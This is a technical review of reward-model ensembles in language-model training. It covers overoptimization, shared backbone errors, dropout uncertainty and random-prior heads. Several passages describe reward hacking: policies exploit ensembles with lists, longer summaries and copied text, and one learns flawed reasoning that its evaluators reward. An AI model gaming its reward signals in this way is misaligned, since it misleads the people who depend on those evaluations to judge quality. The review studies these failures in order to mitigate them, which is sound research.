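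In dialogue, lists became much more common. They appeared in roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data, preferred and rejected alike, but after training they appeared in about 50% of responses for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries of posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original post. On the factual consistency task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which makes a summary safer but less informative.

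The preference data explain some of this. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimization exaggerated both tendencies. Lists are harder to explain, since they were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The five networks still shared an architecture, a source of web text, a pretraining objective and a set of preference labels. Any of these could have led all five to reward lists, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

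Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failure by citing earlier work, which found that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes, where small differences between members change the prediction. Far from the training data, ensembles tend to be overconfident. Optimization moves the responses into those regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

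High confidence can hide the remaining differences between reward models. Suppose three models have learned that longer summaries are better, and add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. For a summary that is one sentence longer than its rival, they predict preference probabilities of 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77. For one that is five sentences longer, the leads are 4, 5 and 6 points and the probabilities are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. These probabilities are almost identical, even though none of the models may have been trained on a summary that long. The spread of the raw rewards grows with length in this example, but the average reward grows just as fast.

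Later work found similar exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on math problems with rewards from several language models that evaluated its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

### Why another study found that finetune ensembles were enough

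*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), reports a more optimistic result. Overoptimization means a language model's reward keeps rising after the true quality of its responses has started to fall. The study tested only finetune ensembles. Its five reward models started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, so they differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. Most experiments used reward models with just 44 million parameters.

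Coste and colleagues combined the members' scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes responses that the members disagree about. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, compared with the 64 that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

Neither of the two cautious rules led to any overoptimization in best-of-n, even when 25% of the training labels were flipped at random. The plain mean did overoptimize with the flipped labels. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% without the flipped labels and about 75% with them.

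In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and stopped it when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final responses noticeably worse.

With flipped labels, the members' variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Some of the errors the language model exploited must therefore have been specific to individual members, so the members' disagreement was still of some use even though they shared a backbone.

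The studies probably differ most in the source of their labels and evaluations. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for both. Its scores are correct by definition, so if it overrates long answers or lists, an ensemble that learns to do the same has made no error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human labels, and their results suggest that the choice of evaluator matters. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with T5-XXL, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles.

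Random label flips are also a mild kind of noise. They don't depend on a response's content, so the ensemble members don't all learn the same wrong rule from them. A hurried human labeler, however, might systematically favor copied sentences, and every member could learn that preference.

The two studies also ran reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence throughout each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight. They argued that a model partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its current distance from the starting model, so stopping early could make an ensemble look safer than it is.

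A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile the results. As an ensemble grows, the true reward from optimizing against its mean approaches the true reward from optimizing against the average of all the reward models that the training process could produce. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average is correct, but if the average is biased, adding members only brings the result closer to what the biased average would give. The average is probably closer to correct when the labels come from another neural network than when they come from humans.

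Even so, the variance penalty has not always worked as well as it did for Coste and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested it with four reward models that differed only in their seed. The responses still grew toward the model's maximum generation length, as they did in ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the lowest of the four scores instead kept them shorter.

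### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have directly replicated the result with larger networks that differ only in their pretraining seed. A replication would require several full pretraining runs, and most later work has instead shared more of the network between ensemble members to save compute. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share an encoder and differ only in a linear layer.

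The closest evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

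To check that the backbone was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3B Llama and a 2B Gemma with the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. They became close only with roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data.

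These results support the idea that a backbone influences every reward model built from it in ways that fine-tuning with a new seed would not remove. But Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seeds, and one-word answers are very different from the responses people usually compare. The study also didn't measure disagreement within an ensemble.

Results are more mixed for language models used as judges, which are asked directly which of two responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges that differed only in their seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Among the strongest commercial models, however, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

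*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. If the same is true of reward models, separate pretraining may add less variety as models improve. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, about 0.07, between frontier judges and small open models, but they didn't identify the cause.

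An audit of actual reward models supports this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested models from three families and found that averaging four of them reduced error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would. The true figure may be higher, because they measured error against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all the members share. Both of their two-member ensembles came from a single family, so the audit can't show whether mixing families helps.

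### From robust scores to choosing labels

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble's score stays reliable when a language model optimizes against it. They didn't use disagreement to choose which pairs people should label and, unlike Gleave and Irving, didn't measure its rank correlation with error.

An ensemble can pass the first test but fail the second, because averaging cancels individual errors even if the members' disagreement is a poor guide to where those errors are. The results suggest that most of the ensembles' gain came from averaging. For 3B summary models, subtracting the members' standard deviation from their mean changed the win rate of the pretrain ensemble from 90.0% to 89.5% and that of the finetune ensemble from 87.3% to 87.2%. On dialogue, it lowered both by nearly 2 points. It raised win rates only on summaries with the two smaller backbones, by at most 1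 point. Afrin and Shihab also found that no way of combining five reward models chose clearly better responses than the plain mean.

The figures for n = 2 are the most relevant to label selection, since choosing the better of two responses is the same task as predicting which response in a pair is preferred. Among the 3B summary models, those that shared pretraining chose differently on 14.1% of pairs, and those pretrained separately did so on 21.9%. At 220M the figures were 9.6% and 18.9%. A pretrain ensemble would therefore flag many pairs that a finetune ensemble would not. It is unknown whether the models are wrong on these pairs or the pairs are just close to a tie.

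Shared exploits are a more serious problem for active learning. If all five members assign a high probability to a list being better than a paragraph, their disagreement is small and a variance-based rule will not send the pair to a labeler. Random selection would include such pairs in proportion to how often they occur in the pool. A pretrain ensemble could find more errors specific to one backbone and still miss those that cause the most trouble in training.

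Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained networks, so other researchers could repeat Gleave and Irving's oracle experiment with a pretrain ensemble without doing the pretraining themselves.

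## Why members with one backbone agree

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same backbone tend to overrate the same responses. Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all make, because the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Research on fine-tuning helps explain why these models share so many errors.

### Shared error cancels out of disagreement

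Call the difference between the rewards of two responses the margin. The true margin is the one that gives the right preference probability under the Bradley-Terry model. If 70% of readers prefer the first response, it is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. For any preference pair, ensemble member i predicts

margin of member i = true margin + b + eᵢ

where b is the error that the members have in common and eᵢ is the member's own error. More exactly, b is the average error over all the random seeds that a developer could have used for fine-tuning with the same backbone, labels and training recipe. The remainders eᵢ therefore average zero, and they are independent because the developer draws the seeds independently. Let t² be their variance. Both b and t can differ from pair to pair.

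Subtracting one member's margin from another's cancels the true margin and b, leaving the difference between two independent errors, whose expected square is 2t². The variance of the members' predictions is half the average squared difference between two members, so its expected value is t².

Averaging the n margins gives an error of b plus the mean of the eᵢ, so for the ensemble's prediction

expected squared error = b² + t²/n

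Disagreement estimates t², most of which averaging removes anyway. It contains no trace of b², which averaging leaves untouched. Here are two new pairs, A and B, with five members:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error b | 0 | 1.5 |
| Spread t | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected disagreement, t² | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Expected squared error, b² + t²/5 | 0.05 | 2.252 |

Members disagree 25 times as much on pair A as on pair B, yet the expected squared error is about 45 times as large on pair B as on pair A. If real readers split evenly on pair B, most members would still give the first response a probability between 0.80 and 0.83, which would look like justified confidence. A rule that selects pairs by variance would send pair A to the labelers rather than pair B. Adding members would barely reduce the expected squared error on pair B, which is 2.26 with one member and never falls below 2.25.

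Disagreement still tracks expected error when b² and t² rise together. If b were twice t on every pair, the average of five members would have an expected squared error of 4.2t², so ranking pairs by disagreement would also rank them by expected error. The two may rise together on unfamiliar kinds of pairs, because the labels there constrain neither the members' common prediction nor their individual departures from it, so both errors can be large. Small networks that start from random weights probably come closest to this pattern, since they share only their design, training method and data.

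If the shared error b is unrelated to t, disagreement is linked to error only through t²/n, which shrinks as the ensemble grows. With 42 members, this term would produce almost no correlation unless b were also tiny. Gleave and Irving got their best correlation from 42 members, so shared error and disagreement probably rose together to some extent in their ensembles.

The same algebra describes what separate pretraining changes. Split b into u, the error that would appear with any backbone of the same design, and v, the error specific to one backbone. Let s² be the variance of v across backbones. Averaged over backbones, five members then have:

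| | Disagreement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune ensemble | t² | u² + s² + t²/5 |
| Pretrain ensemble | s² + t² | u² + (s² + t²)/5 |

For the 3B summary models, a finetune ensemble had about 47% of the variance of a pretrain ensemble. Its expected squared error, excluding u², would then be about three times the pretrain ensemble's. Neither kind of ensemble can detect u, which may include the shared tendency to score lists highly.

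### Fine-tuned copies stay in one basin

One possible explanation for why b would be large when the members share a backbone is the shape of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the weights. A basin is a region of low loss with no ridges inside it. To test whether two trained networks lie in the same basin, researchers blend their weights in steps, from all of the first network to all of the second, and measure the performance of each blend. If performance dips along the way, there is a barrier between the two networks.

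Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and fine-tuned copies on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. A common starting point therefore keeps two networks together only if it is pretrained.

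The fine-tuned copies were also closer together in weight space:

| Images | Distance between two fine-tuned copies | Distance between two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Neyshabur and colleagues found that two copies of a pretrained network made similar mistakes after fine-tuning. There were fewer examples that only one copy got right than when they compared a fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch.

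The copies fine-tuned on photographs ended up at a distance of about 165 from the pretrained network. If they had moved in unrelated directions, they would have been about 233 apart, but they were 193 apart. Their movements overlapped only in part, so much of the difference between their weights probably had little effect on their predictions. This would also explain how Gleave and Irving's members could differ in every layer and still make much the same predictions.

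The copies' features did differ, though. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two copies fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82 in the first group of layers but only 0.16 in the last, which feeds the final classifier. For networks trained from scratch, the scores were 0.01 and 0.04. Fine-tuning the whole network therefore lets the members differ somewhat, mostly near the output.

A developer could try to push the members further apart, as Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) did with image classifiers in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They first measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its members start from the same pretrained network. On a scene recognition task, an ensemble of five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for five networks with separate pretraining. On an easier task with ten classes, the figures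 were 97.5% and 97.7%.

In a further experiment, the learning rate rose and fell in cycles so that a single run would visit several different solutions. Moderate settings gave more varied members within the basin. Stronger settings pushed the networks out of it, and both the members and the ensemble became less accurate. This is close to the tradeoff that Gleave and Irving conjectured for language models.

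The basin contains some variety that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use. Sadrtdinov and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning one network normally and starting all the other members from that network. On scene recognition, this closed about four fifths of the gap to an ensemble of separately pretrained networks, but on the ten-class task it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The gains are in the accuracy of the averaged prediction, so we can't tell from them whether disagreement among members became a better guide to error.

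*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that, when labels are few, ensembles work better if their members differ in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning. Developers seldom have that option because, as *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out, large models are so expensive to pretrain that providers usually release only one copy.

### A counterexample in text

All of these experiments used images, and text classifiers can behave differently. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied classifiers built from BERT, an early Google language model. The classifiers for each task started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the new head's starting weights and the order of the training data, as in a finetune ensemble without resampling. Even so, they fell into distinct clusters with barriers between them.

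The clusters also generalized differently. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A classifier that only checks for shared words would accept both. Juneja and colleagues found that classifiers in the smaller cluster behaved much like such a word-matching classifier on specially written test sentences, while those in the larger cluster were sensitive to syntax but relied on faulty syntactic shortcuts. Classifiers near the center of their cluster became more firmly part of it during training.

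This is an exception to the idea that one backbone leads to one solution, and it favors ensembles. If some members of a finetune ensemble rely on word overlap and others on syntax, they will disagree on the inputs where the difference matters. But an ensemble includes both kinds only by chance. If one seed in five led to the smaller cluster, an ensemble of five would have no member from it about a third of the time. Members from different clusters also still share a backbone, and can share many other errors. BERT is small by current standards, and it is unclear how often reward models split in this way.

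### Small weight changes reuse inherited features

A basin describes where the members end up. A second line of work describes what they can learn on the way. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, from θ₀ to θ, the output for an input x is roughly

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient, a list of how much the output would change with each weight. Pretraining has already fixed g(x) for every input before anyone collects a preference label. The gradient acts as a very long list of features, and fine-tuning only decides how much weight to put on each.

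In this approximation, a training example affects the prediction on another input in proportion to the overlap between their gradients, g(x) · g(x′), which is called the neural tangent kernel. If the gradients barely distinguished an accurate quotation from an invented one, labels that favor accurate quotations would hardly change any member's predictions about them. Every member would then underrate accuracy by about the same amount, and no choice of seed would expose this shared error.

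A reward model's head starts from random weights, and the effect of a change inside the backbone depends on them, so members don't start with exactly the same gradients. But the head combines thousands of numbers. If no small group of them dominates, the random weights largely average out of the overlap between two inputs' gradients, and different seeds give nearly the same kernel.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the fixed-kernel approximation on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved like learning with a fixed kernel when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. A reward model replaces the layer that predicts words with a new head, so the result may only partly apply to it.

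*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in those experiments the linear behavior did not always appear. The paper encourages it by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. It proves that with a constant penalty of strength λ, this distance never exceeds 2LE/λ, where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights and E is the pretrained network's error on the new training data. Without the penalty, the paper's bound grows as long as training continues.

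When the bound grows, the theorem guarantees little, though the weights may not move far in practice. The proofs also assume a squared loss instead of the preference loss, and the bound on the gap between the real and linear models' outputs loosens with training time. The linear approximation is therefore most trustworthy when fine-tuning is brief or strongly regularized. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found that too strong a penalty hurts performance, which limits how much a developer can improve the approximation by regularizing more.

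### The limits of a frozen backbone

Developers can also freeze the backbone and train only the heads, so large ensembles take little extra compute. Each member then receives a response only as an embedding. If two responses have the same embedding, any one head must give them the same score, whether the head is a single linear layer or a deep network.

Consider a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit, and suppose that the backbone gives both the same embedding. If 95% of readers prefer the correct version, the true margin is about 2.9. Every head predicts a margin of zero, so the members agree perfectly, with b at −2.9 and t at zero. More labels wouldn't change this, because each head receives the same input for both responses. Exact matches must be rare, but near matches cause a similar problem. A linear head with weights w predicts a margin of w · (z − z′), where z and z′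 are the two embeddings. This margin can't exceed the length of w times the distance between the embeddings, so heads with weights of ordinary size will barely disagree when the embeddings are close.

Linear heads have a further problem. Developers often train them with a penalty on large weights:

total loss = preference loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The preference loss is convex in the head's weights, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two settings is never above the average of their losses. The penalty is strictly convex, so at the midpoint of two different settings it is always below the average. If two different settings both minimized the sum of the two, their midpoint would have a lower sum, which is impossible, so there is only one best head. Members trained to convergence on the same data all reach that head, whatever their seed, and their disagreement falls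 to zero on every pair, including unfamiliar ones.

Developers may leave out the penalty or stop training early, and then part of the random starting weights remains. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of the embedding differences in the training pairs, so any part of the starting weights at right angles to all of those differences doesn't change. The members still disagree in those directions, which is useful because the data contain no information about them. But an embedding usually has a few thousand dimensions, and tens of thousands of preference pairs will typically cover all of them, at least weakly. Long enough training then removes the effect of the random start.

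Training each member on its own resample of the data restores some disagreement, but not always where it is needed. If a feature is zero in every training pair, the penalty pulls its weight to zero in every member. The members then agree perfectly about that feature, even though the data provide no evidence about what its weight should be.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare such shortcuts with an exact answer. In linear regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ² and a normal prior of variance λ on each weight (here λ is a variance, not a penalty), the uncertainty that remains after training is

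covariance of the weights = (XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The covariance is largest in the directions that the data cover least. In a direction with no data at all, it equals the prior variance λ.

Osband and colleagues prove that an ensemble can reproduce this exactly if each member trains on labels with fresh noise added and regularizes its weights toward its own random draw from the prior instead of toward zero. Ordinary regularized heads use neither the added noise nor the random draws. Random prior networks extend the use of random draws to neural networks.

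### Would thousands of members be enough?

Gleave and Irving hoped that thousands of members might be enough. More members give a more precise estimate of t², but this strengthens the correlation only to the extent that imprecise estimates had weakened it.

Let the true disagreement t² vary across pairs with mean V and standard deviation cV. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the variance calculated from n of them has the right average on each pair, but it fluctuates around t² with a variance of 2t⁴/(n − 1). Across pairs, the average of t⁴ is V²(1 + c²). The reliability of the estimate is the share of its variation that reflects true differences between pairs:

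reliability = c² / (c² + 2(1 + c²)/(n − 1))

Noise in the estimate multiplies its correlation with error by the square root of the reliability. With c = 1 and 42 members, the reliability is 0.91 and its square root is 0.95. The observed correlation of 0.36 then implies a ceiling of 0.36/0.95, or about 0.38, with infinitely many members. The same ceiling gives a prediction for every ensemble size:

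| Members | Reliability | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 42 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.38 |

The prediction for 3 members is near the 0.25 that Gleave and Irving measured. So the upward trend they saw is roughly what we would expect if extra members only removed noise from the variance, and 42 members are enough to get nearly all of that benefit.

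This calculation is illustrative. Nobody has reported c for these ensembles, but the ceiling hardly depends on it, being 0.40 if c is 0.5 and 0.37 if c is 2. Members with heavier tails than a normal distribution would make the variance noisier and leave more to gain, but with a double-exponential distribution and c = 1, the ceiling is still only 0.40. The formula also uses ordinary correlation, while Gleave and Irving used rank correlation, and it assumes that the pattern of errors is the same for every ensemble size.

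Under these assumptions, using thousands of members seems unlikely to solve the problem if they are all of the same kind. A hypermodel that generates any number of members from one backbone would measure t² almost perfectly but provide no information about b. It could do better only if it also changed what the members have in common, for example by giving them different random priors.

### Monte Carlo dropout before a linear head

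The simplest form of Monte Carlo dropout for a reward model switches off random units of the embedding on each run, just before a linear head reads it. Each unit stays on with probability p, and the model divides the surviving values by p so that the average doesn't change. Let w_j be the head's weight on unit j, and let z_j and z′_j be that unit's values for the two responses. If both responses get the same random mask, the margin in one run is the sum over all units of

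(m_j/p) × w_j × (z_j − z′_j)

where m_j is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The variance of m_j/p is (1 − p)/p and the units are independent, so

variance of the margin = ((1 − p)/p) × sum of w_j²(z_j − z′_j)²

The mask has to be the same for both responses. With separate masks, the differences in the formula become z_j² + z′_j², and the model appears uncertain even when it compares a response with itself.

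Each term in the sum is the squared contribution of one unit to the margin. With p = 0.9, a pair on which three units each contribute 1 has a margin of 3 and a variance of 0.33. A pair on which one unit contributes 3 and another contributes −3 has a margin of 0 and a variance of 2. The second pair gets the higher uncertainty because two strong features conflict. Such a conflict could occur as easily on a pair that resembles thousands of labeled examples as on an unfamiliar one.

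Given the weights, the variance would be the same whether the model had trained on ten labeled examples near the pair or ten thousand. Two responses with identical embeddings get a variance of zero, as they would from an ensemble of heads. The runs also have more in common than the members of a finetune ensemble do, since they all use one set of trained weights. Any error specific to the training of those weights becomes part of b.

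The training data do affect the variance indirectly, because they determine the weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) shows that, in logistic regression, training with dropout acts approximately like a penalty on the variance of the score. The penalty is heaviest on training examples whose predicted probability is close to 0.5. Units that often vary between the responses in such examples therefore end up with smaller weights, while rarer units are penalized much less. As a result, the variance tends to be larger for pairs with unusual features, as it should be. This fails for a unit that never varied in training, because ordinary weight decay shrinks its weight toward zero, which also shrinks the uncertainty it contributes.

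### The dispute over dropout as Bayesian inference

The main theoretical argument for dropout is that its runs approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data. The exact posterior of a neural network is intractable, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a family in which each unit's weights are either a learned vector or zero, which is what dropout produces. They showed that ordinary dropout training with weight decay approximately minimizes the divergence between this family and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a many-layered Bayesian model of functions.

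On this view, the variance of the runs legitimately estimates epistemic uncertainty, and adding a constant for noise in the data gives the total. Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the training data, an ordinary dropout network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. The same network with Monte Carlo dropout also predicted absurd values, but with wide uncertainty. The variance from dropout inside a nonlinear network can therefore reflect distance from the data, which dropout before a linear head does not guarantee.

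Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution doesn't narrow as data accumulate, and he and his colleagues later stated this as a lemma. The training loss is an average over the data plus a penalty, so duplicating the whole data set leaves it unchanged. The best weights and the dropout rate, which the developer set in advance, also stay the same, so the distribution of predictions is identical. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but the problem matters for preference labels because a fixed dropout rate doesn't account for how uncertainty changes with the number of labels. With a uniform prior, the true share of readers who prefer a response has a standard deviation of 0.13 if 7 of 10 sampled readers prefer it, and 0.014 if 700 of 1,000 do.

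One might reply that duplicated data should come with weaker weight decay, because a fixed prior matters less as data accumulate. A linear example suggests that this makes things worse. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, works out dropout for linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. Apply its formulas to a single weight with a prior variance of 1 and N observations of that weight, each with a noise variance of 1, and let the observations average 1. With p = 0.9, the variances are:

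| Observations | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

The exact uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, but the dropout uncertainty rises because the data move the weight away from zero and dropout noise is proportional to the weight. In this example, the weight with the lowest exact uncertainty has the highest dropout uncertainty.

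Defenders of dropout accept much of this but blame the fixed dropout rate. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and propose learning the rate during training, with an objective that pushes it toward zero as data accumulate. In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell. The thesis chapter proves that, in linear regression, the best rate approaches zero as the data grow without limit. Osband and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees how quickly the uncertainty shrinks.

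Another defense keeps the fixed rate but reinterprets it. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) treats dropout noise as part of the prior, which is chosen before seeing data, so the rate has no reason to fall. This answers the theoretical complaint but gives up the claim that the noise level measures what the model has yet to learn. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) also traces the failure to narrow to the fixed rate, and treats dropout as a model in its own right instead of an approximation to another model's posterior. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) are more critical. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, they argue that dropout changes the Bayesian model it is meant to approximate, and they found that dropout gave the true model zero probability on problems with a known exact answer.

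With dropout before a linear head, learning the dropout rate does not change which preference pairs a variance rule selects for labeling unless the weights change too. The rate affects the variance only through the factor (1 − p)/p, which multiplies every pair's variance by the same number and so leaves the pairs in the same order. A better rate can still make the overall level of uncertainty more realistic.

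## Small heads with random priors

Two experiments at Google DeepMind are the strongest evidence that reward models can share a backbone and still disagree usefully. In both, small heads took the embeddings of one language model as input, and the researchers used the heads' disagreement to choose which responses a simulated rater should compare. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports that this cut the number of labels needed by about a factor of ten. A larger experiment in 2026 matched standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000.

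Gleave and Irving found no gain from choosing pairs by disagreement. One difference is that each DeepMind head has its own random component, which keeps the heads' predictions different until training on labels makes them agree. But the DeepMind researchers also changed the pool of candidates, the training schedule and the measure of success, and some of the savings come from those changes.

### How random priors keep heads apart

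*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) provides the general framework. An epistemic neural network takes an ordinary input, such as a prompt and response, plus a random number or vector z called the epistemic index. Variation in the output as z changes represents uncertainty that more data might remove. An ensemble is the simplest case, where z is the index of the member that makes the prediction.

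This definition leaves open where useful variation should come from. In their 2018 work on randomized prior functions, Osband and colleagues had already proposed a source. To build each head, a developer would:

1. Draw a small network with random weights, called the prior network, and never train it.
2. Add a second small network whose weights can change.
3. Use the sum of the two outputs as the head's reward.
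4. Train the second network so that this sum fits the labels.

Each trained network learns to correct for the random network it is paired with where there are labels, so the heads make similar predictions there. The random differences between heads remain where there are no labels, because nothing forces this correction.

Suppose every network is linear and every embedding has two coordinates. The predicted margin between two responses then depends only on the difference between their embeddings. The training data contain many copies of one pair, whose difference is (1, 0). Readers prefer the first response 73% of the time, so the true margin is 1. The prior network has weights (2, 1.5) in head 1 and (−1, −0.5) in head 2. Training moves the other network's weights from zero to (−1, 0) in head 1 and to (2, 0) in head 2.

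| | Seen pair, (1, 0) | Similar pair, (0.9, 0.2) | Unseen pair, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, prior + trained | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| Head 2, prior + trained | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| Predicted preferences | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.77 and 0.69 | 0.82 and 0.38 |

The heads' predictions agree on the seen pair, differ slightly on the similar pair and conflict on the unseen pair. Two ordinary linear heads with a penalty on large weights would both predict 0.5 for the unseen pair, and their agreement would look like low uncertainty.

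Disagreement among the members is a good guide to error when it rises with their shared error. Random priors encourage this by increasing disagreement on embeddings unlike those in the training data, where the shared error is also likely to be large. They can't help when the backbone gives two responses the same embedding, because each prior network then gives both the same reward too.

In linear regression, the heads match Bayesian uncertainty exactly only if each head is trained with fresh label noise, but the DeepMind experiments trained all the heads on the same labels. For a single weight with a prior variance of 1 and N observations with a noise variance of 1, the exact remaining variance is 1/(1 + N), but heads that share their labels have a variance of only 1/(1 + N)². After 10 observations, that is 0.008 instead of 0.091. Such heads quickly become overconfident, though in this simple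 case they still rank weights correctly by uncertainty, which is what a selection rule needs.

Instead of using a separate prior network, a developer can also penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. The two methods are equivalent in linear regression but not in neural networks. Osband and colleagues compared them on a game that gives a reward only after an unbroken run of correct moves. Ensembles with separate prior networks handled long runs, while the penalty brought little or no benefit. The researchers suggest that penalizing the weights of a large network does little to control its outputs. The 2024 DeepMind experiment used the penalty, and the 2026 experiment used separate prior networks.

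A more compact design, the epinet, is one small network that takes the embedding and a random vector z as input, so varying z can produce any number of ensemble members. It also contains a fixed random part. Osband and colleagues found that adding an epinet to a classifier of ImageNet photographs hardly changed its error rate, but made it better at predicting sets of labels than an ensemble of 100 full networks. The classifier and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

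### A reply to Gleave and Irving

A DeepMind team that included Irving first tested the epinet on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022). They added an epinet to BERT and fine-tuned it on standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. By training on the examples where the epinet was most uncertain, the team needed half as many labels to match the performance of ordinary training on the full data set.

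Ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout also improved active learning, although the epinet did as well with less computation. Random priors on a shared backbone may therefore not be essential. The difference from Gleave and Irving's result more likely comes from the task. There is usually a right answer to whether one sentence follows from another, and Mussmann and Liang's analysis of simple classifiers predicts active learning to help more where the achievable error rate is low.

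The training procedure may also have contributed. At every step, it ranked a batch of candidates by uncertainty and trained on the most uncertain ones, including examples that already had labels. The model could therefore train more often on uncertain examples as well as receive new labels for them. Osband and colleagues also report higher final accuracy, which suggests that focusing on uncertain examples helped even when labels were not scarce.

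### The 2024 experiment on preferences

Dwaracherla and colleagues moved from classification to preferences. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, as a frozen backbone. Ten heads took its embeddings as input, each with two hidden layers of 128 units.

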